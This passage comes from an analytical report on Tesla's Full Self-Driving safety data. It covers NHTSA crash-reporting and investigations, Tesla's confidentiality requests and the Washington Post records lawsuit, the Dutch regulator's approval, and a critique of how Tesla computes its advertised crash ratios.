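- the miles those cars had driven, split by whether FSD was engaged

For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the software detected and planned to do, what warnings it gave and what the driver did. Tesla also had to hand over the logs and video, and assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA asked about Tesla's internal tests, its changes to the software and whether it planned a recall.

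Tesla had until January 19, 2026, to respond. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation data* (2026) reports that on January 12 Tesla told NHTSA it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. Tesla also complained that answering several NHTSA investigations at once was "unduly burdensome" and was making its answers worse. NHTSA moved the deadline to February 23. Shortly before that date, Tesla asked for more time to produce the video and data files for individual incidents, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those files to March 9.

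Electrek sees a pattern of delay and wants NHTSA to be more aggressive, but Tesla's arithmetic for the first delay holds up. At 300 a day, 8,313 records take about 28 working days, or until roughly February 20, when Tesla later said it expected to finish its list of incidents. Tesla had to sort through these records, and there is no reason to think each one was a violation. The second delay is harder to excuse. Tesla said it could not begin querying for the files until the list was complete, but it could presumably have started with the dozens of incidents NHTSA had given it in December.

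The investigation was still open in early April, when Insurance Journal reported that NHTSA and Tesla had met several times about it. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall, an upgrade or a closure in the case since then.

### Miles, near misses and advertised figures

NHTSA clearly considers mileage useful, since it demanded Tesla's in the traffic-violation case. It could have added miles and fleet size to the routine reports when it renewed the order in May 2026, but it declined. In its renewal notice, NHTSA called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for identifying crashes that deserve a closer look. It said that the order was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, that collecting miles would change the order's focus and add to companies' work, and that investigators could request mileage later if they needed it.

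This is a good argument for many defects. When several Teslas run the red light at one intersection in Joppa, investigators can see that something is wrong without knowing how many miles Teslas have driven. They can also use the crashes to decide where to look.

The argument is weaker for a defect that makes an ordinary kind of crash more common. Suppose Tesla reports 100 crashes in one month and 150 in a later one. If its customers drove 500 million miles with the software on in the first month and 750 million in the second, the rate has stayed at 20 crashes per 100 million miles. If they drove 500 million miles in both, the rate has risen to 30, perhaps because of a bad update. The crash reports could look the same in both cases. NHTSA can ask for the mileage once it suspects a problem, but it would have no reason to suspect this one without already having the mileage.

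The burden on Tesla would also be small, because it already counts FSD miles for its own statistics. By February 2026 it was advertising a total of more than 8 billion. Some other carmakers receive little data from their cars and might struggle to produce a figure, but the order already lets a company leave a question unanswered if it explains why it cannot answer.

NHTSA also declined to collect reports of near misses, again because of the extra work, and here its case is better. Drivers take over from FSD for many reasons, from a child in the road to impatience with a slow lane change. Each company would have to decide which takeovers were near misses, and two companies could easily decide differently. NHTSA would receive many reports and might learn little from comparing them.

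Still, the data NHTSA gets now is a very poor substitute. It had linked 80 incidents to FSD by December 2025. Over Tesla's 8 billion miles, that is about one traffic violation per 100 million miles, which is implausibly low for any driver, human or automated. The figure mostly reflects how rarely people report alarming incidents to NHTSA when nobody is hurt.

Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to investigate. In September 2026 someone asked it to look into Tesla's taxis speeding through active school zones, and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, but the agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. Petitions can bring dangerous driving to investigators' attention before anyone gets hurt, if someone films it.

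Some commenters on the renewal wanted independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it does not rely on companies' reports alone. When another commenter raised misleading marketing, NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of the renewal. Tesla can therefore comply with the order without showing NHTSA how it calculated the safety figures in its advertising.

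NHTSA may not be able to treat marketing and defects as such separate issues. It uses the crash reports partly to judge whether companies design their systems for foreseeable misuse, and an owner who has read that FSD is several times safer than a human driver may watch the road less carefully. If the advertising makes inattention more likely, the car needs better warnings and driver monitoring.

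### The senators' proposals

Three weeks after NHTSA published its renewal notice, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked it to collect much more data. In a letter that Markey's office released on June 16, 2026, they criticized Tesla's safety statistics and urged NHTSA to make every company report its miles, the number of vehicles it has deployed, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. They also wanted companies to hand over the data and methods behind any safety claim they make in public.

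Part of this is already in the crash reports, which have fields for injury severity and road type. Miles broken down by road type would be the valuable addition, because a single total for each company would mix highway and city driving.

The senators also asked for reports on incidents without a crash, including traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and encounters with school buses, pedestrians and cyclists. This is more practical than asking for near misses in general, because companies could report events like passing a school bus with its stop arm out or blocking a fire engine without much argument about what counts. However, a carmaker whose customers do the driving would miss many of these events unless its cars could detect them.

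The letter gave NHTSA until July 6 to say whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims about FSD, and whether it had asked Tesla for the underlying data in any investigation. The second question is partly answered by NHTSA's December 2025 information request, which required Tesla to provide the miles driven with FSD on and off. The public may not see those figures, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers in an investigation confidential, much as it does with its crash narratives.

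NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and if it publishes a proposal, the public will be able to comment on what companies should report. A regulation would also make the reporting requirement more secure. The current order expires in April 2028, and in late 2024 one of the president-elect's transition teams recommended scrapping it, according to Consumer Reports.

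## Confidential business information and the Washington Post lawsuit

Even if NHTSA collected everything the senators want, the public might not see it. A company can ask the agency to keep its information confidential, and in March 2026 a federal court ruled that NHTSA may withhold Tesla's crash narratives and software versions. The court had to decide how Tesla treats that information and whether releasing it would hurt Tesla's business, but not whether the information reflects well or badly on the cars.

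### How Tesla gets a field blacked out

NHTSA's rules for confidential business information are in 49 C.F.R. Part 512. A company marks the material it wants kept private and sends the agency's chief counsel a request with its reasons and a signed certificate. Among other things, it has to explain how it protects the information and whether anyone outside the company has already seen it. If the chief counsel denies the request, the company has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration.

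On March 3, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on eight crashes that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order. Six days later, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, to withhold everything in its answer that it had marked as confidential. Tesla wrote that it customarily keeps such information private, though it shares some with advisers bound to secrecy and with other government agencies. It also wrote that release would cause "substantial competitive harm", because the material showed what its software can do, what data its cars capture and transmit, and how the company investigates incidents.

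Tesla gave no reason specific to any of the eight crashes. It could have sent the same letter if other drivers had hit eight parked Teslas, or if eight Teslas had run red lights. Tesla had already used the same opening paragraph in two earlier letters, both titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). The first, from November, accompanied its initial answers in NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late crash reports, and the second, from December, concerned 22 other crashes.

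Other carmakers also request confidentiality. Ford asked NHTSA to protect information about the company's internal processes in an investigation of its cars, although it does not withhold its crash narratives.

### When NHTSA may publish confidential information

Another section of the vehicle safety law, 49 U.S.C. 30167, limits what NHTSA can do with a company's secrets. It applies to information covered by the Trade Secrets Act. Under that act, a federal employee who discloses such secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. NHTSA may share the information with officials who carry out the safety law, use it in proceedings under that law, or publish it in a form that preserves confidentiality, such as industry totals. NHTSA may not use the section to withhold information from a congressional committee entitled to it.

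NHTSA may also publish confidential information if it decides that doing so is necessary to carry out the law's purpose of reducing crashes and the deaths and injuries they cause. It could therefore release Tesla's narratives even if they qualify as confidential. But necessity is a demanding condition, and NHTSA could reasonably argue that publication is unnecessary because its own investigators already read the narratives. The best reply is probably that investigators have limited time and outside readers ask different questions, as they did about Tesla's remote drivers.

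A newspaper that sues for the data usually has to argue that NHTSA had no right to withhold them.

### The test under Exemption 4

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else, but "confidential" is hard to define.

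For decades, when a company had been required to give the government information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much individual stores took in through food stamps, and a grocers' trade group fought the release. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

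Harm still matters because Congress amended the Act in 2016. An agency may now withhold a record under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The newspaper's request was too old for this condition to apply. In newer cases, including the one about Tesla, judges in Washington have required genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, in a way that would dissuade others from giving the government similar information.

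That last part doesn't fit crash reports well. Companies must file them or risk fines, so they cannot lawfully respond to publication by not reporting. But they could write vaguer narratives, which would make the reports less useful to NHTSA as well.

### The Post's case

According to Wolfe's *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits*, NHTSA had lost an earlier records lawsuit over Tesla, brought by a researcher who wanted the data behind the agency's claim that Autosteer reduced crashes. In 2024, the Washington Post sued NHTSA for fuller records of crashes involving driver assistance, in *WP Co. v. NHTSA*. The Post complained that the public data left out important details about the technology in use and about where and how the crashes happened.

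Tesla joined the case on NHTSA's side and in June 2025 asked the judge to rule against the Post without a trial. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that if the reports showed which software and hardware each car had, rivals could work out how many crashes were linked to each version. They could then "assess the efficacy" of Tesla's technology and learn at little cost what Tesla had spent heavily to find out. Tesla's motion also warned of "disparagement harm", in which rivals might draw "speculative conclusions" about a version or feature and use them to promote their own products over Tesla's (quoted in Hurd, 2025, *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*).

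The Post answered that versions are hardly secret, since Tesla drivers can look theirs up on the car's touchscreen or in the phone app.

The court ruled on March 25, 2026. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of public-records rulings, gives the results for each kind of data:

| Information | NHTSA's ground for withholding it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's software and hardware versions | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold it |
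| Tesla's narratives | Exemption 4 | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's operational design domain data | Exemption 4 | NHTSA has not yet shown that release would cause harm |
| Other manufacturers' data | Exemption 4 | NHTSA has not justified withholding it |
| Exact crash locations | Exemption 6, on personal privacy | Undecided until the court has more information |

The Post argued that drivers can see their car's driver-assistance version on its touchscreen. The judge rejected this argument because looking up one car's version does not reveal the versions in all the crashes Tesla has reported to the government. The judge seems right about what Tesla keeps private. Unfortunately, researchers would need that same information to compare versions.

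Tesla won on versions and narratives partly because it took part in the case. The judge held that what matters is how a company itself treats the information, not how its industry does. A company's requests for confidentiality, and NHTSA's decisions to grant them, may suggest how the company treats the information but cannot prove it alone. Tesla's submission filled some of the gaps in NHTSA's evidence, but the other manufacturers' data apparently had no such support. The same court reasoned similarly that day in a case against the National Cancer Institute, whose witness had not shown how he or she knew a medical journal's privacy practices.

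The judge also considered that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, with few exceptions, and that Tesla had come to rely on this. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because NHTSA's past willingness to withhold Tesla's data now helps justify withholding more of it.

FOIA Advisor describes NHTSA's redaction of the operational design domain data as improper, but also reports that the judge found a real factual dispute over whether release would cause harm. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) likewise reports that NHTSA failed to meet its burden of proof. NHTSA can therefore try again with better evidence. The same court left the Treasury that option in *Government Accountability Project v. U.S. Department of Treasury*, when it refused "without prejudice" to let the department withhold an oil company's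 license application.

Still, Tesla has a harder case to make here, because it is not obvious what a rival would gain from learning that a Tesla crashed on the kind of road its software was meant for.

The judge thought the privacy interest in the crash locations was barely more than trivial, since the spreadsheet does not itself identify anyone, and that the public interest was "not insignificant". But the court wanted to know more about the privacy interests before weighing them against the public interest.

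No appeal or later ruling appears to have followed, and the public file looks much the same. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. All three fields, including the operational design domain, were still blacked out in both crash reports.

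Tesla may have weakened its position against future requests for crash records. Seven weeks after the ruling, the narratives of its taxi crashes became public because it had dropped its confidentiality claim. Someone who requests newer records could argue that Tesla no longer customarily keeps crash narratives private. Tesla would presumably answer that it still keeps them private for customers' cars.

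### Reasons that fit good and bad data

A court's decision to uphold the redactions reveals almost nothing about how the cars drive. Suppose one carmaker's narratives show that other drivers caused nearly all its crashes, and another's show its software steering into barriers. If both carmakers keep the narratives private and can describe how a rival might profit from them, both would probably win under Exemption 4.

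Tesla's argument about free lessons for rivals also applies whether the data show faults or strengths. Engineers at another company could learn from a fault that Tesla found and fixed, or from a part of the system that performs unusually well. The argument is more convincing for detailed logs than for narratives. The taxi narratives Tesla has released mostly describe where the vehicles were and what hit what, which would not help anyone much to build a competing system.

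The disparagement argument is not necessarily an admission that Tesla's safety record is poor, because a company with a good record can also fear that crash data would put people off buying its cars. Hurd thinks the motion comes down to that fear, which may be part of the reason for it. Suppose 1.5 million cars run one version of the software and have 300 reported crashes, while 100,000 cars run another version and have 40. If all the cars drive equally far, the first version has half the crash rate of the second. A rival could still accurately advertise that the first version was involved in more than seven times as many crashes.

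If the first version instead had 1,200 crashes, its crash rate would be twice that of the second. The rival's advertisement would then be right about which version had the higher rate, and Tesla could still file the same motion.

Tesla has a legal reason to talk about rivals rather than customers. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington said that competitive harm meant harm from competitors' use of the information, not from embarrassing publicity or unhappy customers. The Supreme Court has since replaced the test that the appeals court was applying, but a careful lawyer would still describe the harm in terms of what competitors might do. The motion's wording is therefore a poor guide to what worries Tesla most.

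The argument is still not strong. Tesla told the court that rivals' conclusions could be flawed because a report may reflect only a preliminary investigation. That is a fair point about a report filed five days after a crash, but less so about one filed in 2022. Tesla's claim that the data would let rivals assess its software is also in tension with its claim that conclusions drawn from the data would be speculative. Tesla can reconcile the two by arguing that rivals could use poor data in advertising even if the data were of little use to their engineers.

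Withholding crash narratives can also lead to disparagement. Fortune, for example, did not have the narrative of a Tesla taxi's collision with an SUV and misreported which vehicle hit the other.

Tesla could also answer a misleading crash count by publishing the miles driven on each software version. Doing so would help a company with a good safety record and hurt one with a bad record, so the disparagement argument is somewhat more useful as an excuse to a company with a bad record. But mileage by version would also show rivals how quickly Tesla's customers adopt each release, which even a company with excellent data might prefer to keep private.

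### The Dutch file

Unlike NHTSA, European regulators must assess the safety of a system like FSD and approve it before customers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of work and is now asking the whole EU to accept it. RDW has refused to publish its test results or explain how it measured safety.

In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* described emails in which Tesla had pressed RDW for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 a Tesla employee wanted RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that Tesla could provide no more information "until this matter is clarified". RDW replied that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. The worry behind the American harm test is that companies will share less if agencies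 publish more, and in this case it was realistic. A company applying for approval can withhold information to bargain, although it risks delaying its application, but a company that must report a crash does not have that choice.

Popa wrote that RDW had sealed its review at Tesla's request. RDW denies this and told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Its policy of not releasing business and manufacturing data that companies give it in confidence is older than FSD and appears in an official notice (RDW, 2014). So the refusal is only weak evidence that this file contains something bad. But RDW has not explained how its own conclusions, or a summary of FSD's test results, would reveal anything a competitor could use. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, told Reuters that he saw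 no reason why such details could not be public.

RDW has described the amount of testing in some detail. In RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after Dutch members of parliament had discussed the approval with the responsible minister in June, it reports:

- more than 1,000 test runs of its own
- over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads
- data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with FSD in Europe

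RDW compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. This was substantial work, and the approval is some evidence in FSD's favor. But RDW's conclusion is modest. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and by June "at least as safe". It has published no figures to support either statement, and neither compares FSD with an ordinary human driver, which is the comparison Tesla makes in its advertising.

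RDW also says that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", but it does not define a relevant incident. The distance is about 15 million miles. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, driving that far would lead to about 0.2 deaths on average, so no fatal crashes is the most likely outcome whether FSD is somewhat safer than average or somewhat worse.

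Without the file, outsiders also cannot tell how much RDW's concessions to Tesla on parts of the review matter. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla argued its own test reports should suffice, without an RDW inspector traveling to witness the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW's independent tests may well have made up for this. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, as telling the public, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively".

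Within days of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, challenged it in a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). EU member states may vote on the approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. RDW has shared some of its testing information with other regulators, and those in six countries told Reuters that they could not release data on FSD's testing or performance either.

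Not all European authorities share RDW's confidence. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD in its current form, because of speeding and weak driver monitoring. Finland's agency said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether drivers could safely take back control if the system suddenly made a mistake.

The most useful disclosure so far has come from Norway's road authority, which has reviewed data from the Dutch assessment. It told Reuters that those data are "not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website", and told drivers by email that Tesla's published figures make the cars look safer than the data regulators are reviewing do. This is evidence against Tesla's advertised figures from people who have seen some of the data the public cannot see, but it does not show that FSD is dangerous.

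## Tesla's published safety statistics and the data needed to check them

Norway's road authority was comparing the Dutch data with the figures on Tesla's FSD safety page. In late 2025 Tesla claimed on that page that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average American vehicle. Motorhead noted that by November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer. Most of that ratio comes from Tesla's choice of comparison. Compared with Teslas that people drive themselves, FSD's advantage is about 2.5 to one by Tesla's count, and about two to one on similar roads.

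### What Tesla publishes

In February 2026 Tesla released the counts behind its North American figures. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives them as follows:

| Who or what was driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| A person, in a Tesla with active safety features | More than 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
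| A person, in a Tesla without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| "U.S. average" | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

By these figures, FSD travels eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, but only 2.4 times as far as a person driving a Tesla with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. By July, the FSD figure had risen to 5.5 million miles between major collisions, while the figure for manual driving with those features was still 2.2 million, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026).

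Tesla gives its definitions in *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators. A major collision fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. A minor collision fires none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, whoever was at fault.

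Tesla estimates the "U.S. average" by dividing the miles that all American vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. The crash figure comes from a sample that NHTSA investigates in detail. In the U.S. figure, a car with a dented bumper counts if the other car needed a tow, whereas a Tesla counts in Tesla's figure only if its own restraints deployed.

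Tesla has no national count of minor collisions that uses its own definition, so it assumes that American drivers in general have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as people driving Teslas, about three to one. Its claim of "7x fewer" minor collisions, still on the support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in August, depends on that assumption. In the July figures, FSD went 2.2 times as far between minor collisions as people driving Teslas, who went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the "U.S. average". Multiplying the two gives 7.4. Any error in the major-collision baseline therefore also affects the minor-collision baseline, so the minor-collision claim does not corroborate the major-collision claim. Tesla also uses the proportions in its own fleet to split the national average into highway and non-highway rates.

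### From Autopilot reports to the FSD page

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash statistics in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag, after NHTSA had published a figure for Autosteer in 2017. Tesla's early reports gave separate rates for Autopilot, for active safety features alone and for neither. In the second quarter of 2021 Tesla introduced a broader category, "Autopilot technology". InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes the new wording. The change apparently left no separate figure for people driving Teslas with only active safety features on, which had been the most useful comparison in the reports.

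The old reports also gave no crash counts or mileage, as Electrek (2025) complained, so readers could not combine quarters or estimate how much of a change was due to chance. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology and a US average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine. In 2021, Tesla had put the US average at one crash per 484,000 miles. American driving did not improve by 45% in four years, so Tesla had presumably changed how it calculated the average.

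Tesla's executives rounded the ratio up. Chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer", although the statistic mixed FSD with Autopilot. Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated this in November at the meeting where shareholders approved Elon Musk's pay package. Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes, or about seven times fewer.

Tesla had changed its method for the chart by dropping Autopilot from the figures, separating highways from other roads and restoring the comparison with manually driven Teslas. These changes were improvements. Autopilot had raised the average because people use it mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer. But Tesla kept the tow-truck baseline, which drew most of the later criticism.

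### Airbags and tow trucks

For an investigation published on May 28, 2026, Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten of them called the statistics misleading marketing.

The largest measurable error came from comparing Tesla's count of airbag crashes with a national count of tow-away crashes. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to deploy an airbag, so the national count includes many crashes that Tesla's would leave out. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the older comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, and the ratio fell from ten to about three. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it.

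Tesla has publicly defended using the tow-away sample on the grounds that it is closer to Tesla's major collisions than the alternatives are. NHTSA's broader crash sample consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and its third database covers only deaths. However, the tow-away data record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used only the crashes in which they did. Senators Markey and Blumenthal suggested in their June letter that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose. The availability of a better figure is some evidence that it did, though Tesla has disclosed which figure it used.

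Two smaller mismatches make Tesla look worse in the comparison. Some crashes are never reported to police, which makes the national rate look too low, though crashes that need a tow truck are less likely to go unreported. Tesla also counts collisions as major when only a seat-belt pretensioner fired, and a count of airbag deployments alone would exclude these.

### Old cars and easy roads

The average Tesla on American roads is 4.1 years old, while the average vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility. Koopman told Reuters that comparing the two was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. Newer cars of nearly every make have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, so part of the safety benefit Tesla credits to FSD comes from features that other recent cars also have.

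Nobody has published a good estimate of how much this matters, and the available figures are puzzling. If Benedetti's factor of three also applies to the newer baseline, the average American vehicle goes about two million miles between airbag crashes, hardly fewer than the 2.2 million for a Tesla driven manually with active safety features. The factor may be too large for the newer data, or old cars may have fewer airbags to fire. Tesla owners may also use FSD for the easy stretches and drive the hard ones themselves, which would make manual driving in a Tesla look worse than it is.

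Tesla answers the age objection by comparing FSD with its own cars, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". This is a good answer, but it supports a ratio of about 2.5, and Tesla instead advertises the ratio to the national estimate. Koopman made the same point in *New Tesla FSD safety data* in November 2025, using the highway figures alone. FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions on highways, 5.9 times the national estimate but only 1.8 times the figure for Teslas with active safety features.

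The mix of roads also favors FSD. In 2025 highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles in Teslas. Splitting the figures into highway and non-highway removes some of this bias, but Koopman objected that Tesla's definition of a highway was unclear. He also found it suspicious that Tesla's baseline made highways about three times safer than other roads, when federal data show more deaths per mile on rural roads than on urban ones. That argument is weak because rural roads include many two-lane roads that are nothing like a freeway, and because the federal data he cited count deaths rather than airbag crashes.

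His point about easy miles is stronger. Bright sun, for instance, can make FSD switch itself off, and the driver then takes over in conditions that are dangerous for anyone. Research that Reuters cites also found that people often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. Both effects bias the statistics in FSD's favor by an unknown amount.

The share of FSD miles driven off highways has also risen, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, according to Motorhead. City driving produces more collisions per mile, so at Tesla's 2025 rates, this shift alone would raise the overall collision rate by about 7%, even if FSD drove as well as before on each kind of road. Motorhead treats a fall in miles per collision as a sign that FSD has become less safe, but the shift would also cause such a fall.

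### Five seconds, and crashes Tesla never hears about

Suppose FSD steers toward a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later. Tesla counts this as manual driving in its statistics, but NHTSA, which uses a 30-second window, counts it as a crash with the system engaged.

Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognize a hazard and take control. Koopman answers that people can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger. A 30-second window could count crashes that FSD had no part in, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. The five-second window favors FSD, but nobody outside Tesla knows by how much.

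A rough check suggests that the effect is not enormous. Tesla's customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD in early 2026. At that pace they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles from January to September, which implies about 1,000 major collisions at a rate of one per 5.5 million miles. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbags deployed among those Tesla reported to NHTSA for those months. The count from NHTSA reports should be higher than the estimate, because it uses the longer window, includes Autopilot, and includes crashes in which only the other car's airbag fired. But the estimate may be too high because the mileage may include driving outside the United States, and the count may rise if late reports arrive. Both figures also rely on data from Tesla, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

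Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that its automatic count can also miss crashes that destroy the car's transmitter. This makes FSD look safer in any comparison with police-reported crashes. It matters less in comparisons between two groups of Teslas, because a manually driven car can lose its transmitter too.

A few missing crashes would hardly change a total of 830, but they could change a death rate considerably, because 4.4 billion miles would produce about 50 deaths at the national rate. Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD, arguing that its cars cannot tell whether anyone was hurt. Koopman replies that Tesla could count lawsuits or draw a sample from its own insurance business, and that it must report deaths and injuries to NHTSA anyway.

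The senators repeated objections from Reuters and Koopman about airbags, vehicle age, the five-second window and lost data, so their letter is not further evidence. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026). Reuters had earlier asked NHTSA about the safety claims, and the agency referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising.

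### What the data labelers saw

Reuters also interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who annotated video from Teslas to train the software. The labelers described clips of FSD failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, striking animals without braking and driving into construction zones. Two labelers had seen it nearly hit children. Some clips showed drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognized a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Seven of the nine labelers said they would not trust FSD to drive them.

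Reuters did not see the videos. The labelers' job was to look at mistakes, so their impressions are weak evidence of how often FSD makes them. But their accounts are evidence of failures that did not become collisions because a driver caught them in time. A team in Palo Alto with special access specialized in near misses involving pedestrians.

The labelers also described two large screens in Tesla's Utah office that showed the miles FSD had driven between driver interventions. One labeler said the number went up and down "like the stock market". Tesla evidently measures how often drivers have to intervene, and that data would help outsiders separate the software's record from the driver's.

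### How a ratio of seven can shrink

The following example uses invented numbers, all per 100 million miles. The first row is close to Tesla's real rates, but the size of every later correction is made up.

| Comparison | Benchmark crashes | FSD crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD airbag crashes against all vehicles in tow-away crashes | 140 | 20 | 7.0 |
| Airbag crashes on both sides | 70 | 20 | 3.5 |
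| Benchmark cars as new as the Teslas | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| The same mix of roads | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| FSD crashes within 30 seconds instead of five | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |

FSD's driving is the same in every row. None of the corrections is extreme, but because they multiply, together they remove more than three-quarters of the ratio. Somewhat larger corrections would make FSD look worse than the benchmark, while smaller ones would leave it with a big advantage. Koopman wrote that, with a fair comparison, it "could well turn out that FSD is more dangerous. Or not."

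### FSD against other Teslas

Koopman wrote that before Tesla released its European dashboard in September 2026. The dashboard contains the best public evidence for FSD. It gives collision counts and miles driven on four kinds of road in North America from January to October 2025. The rates below are major collisions per million miles, and the manual column covers Teslas with active safety features.

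| Road | FSD | Manual | FSD lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Arterial, a main through road | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector, a busy town street | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local access, such as a residential street | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

Across all roads, people driving Teslas had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD did. Anyone can now correct this ratio for road mix using the manual rates in the table. At those rates, people driving FSD's 1.9 billion miles on the same roads would have had about 750 major collisions. FSD had 382, so the corrected ratio is about two.

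The difference is still large, and it is not due to chance. Tesla calculates that the true reduction on highways is probably between 34% and 54%. RDW also spent several months auditing the data with Tesla, including checking whether FSD or a person had been driving in each collision and whether any collision appeared twice. This audit makes the dashboard more credible than an ordinary company web page.

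Tesla warns that it has not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones. It also warns that the results are associations and do not prove that FSD causes fewer collisions. It says it cannot currently sort the whole fleet's data by these conditions. Time of day is surprising here, since the cars log so much about each trip.

These conditions could account for much of the remaining gap. If half of all crash risk fell in the hardest fifth of driving, and people always switched FSD off for it, FSD would appear about 1.6 times safer even if it and the driver were equally safe on any given stretch of road. Real drivers are less consistent, but the example shows how strong the effect can be without anyone manipulating the data. FSD's best result is on arterials, where its collision rate is nearly as low as on highways. It may handle these roads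 especially well, or people may use it on the quieter ones.

The two groups of cars also differ. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer. The manual figures cover 25 billion miles in ten months, or 30 billion a year, which is about the annual mileage Tesla gives for its whole American fleet. Tesla therefore seems to be comparing newer cars with cars of many ages, which again favors FSD.

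The European figures have the same structure but far fewer collisions. Tesla announced in September that FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas in the five European countries that allowed it, based on more than 100 million kilometers. Reuters gives the number of FSD collisions as 12. The ratio had been 5.2 in July, over 65 million kilometers, and EVwire describes it as having settled at 4.1, but 12 collisions are too few for the ratio to have settled. Chance could produce a ratio of 4.1 if the true ratio were anywhere from about 2.3 to 8.

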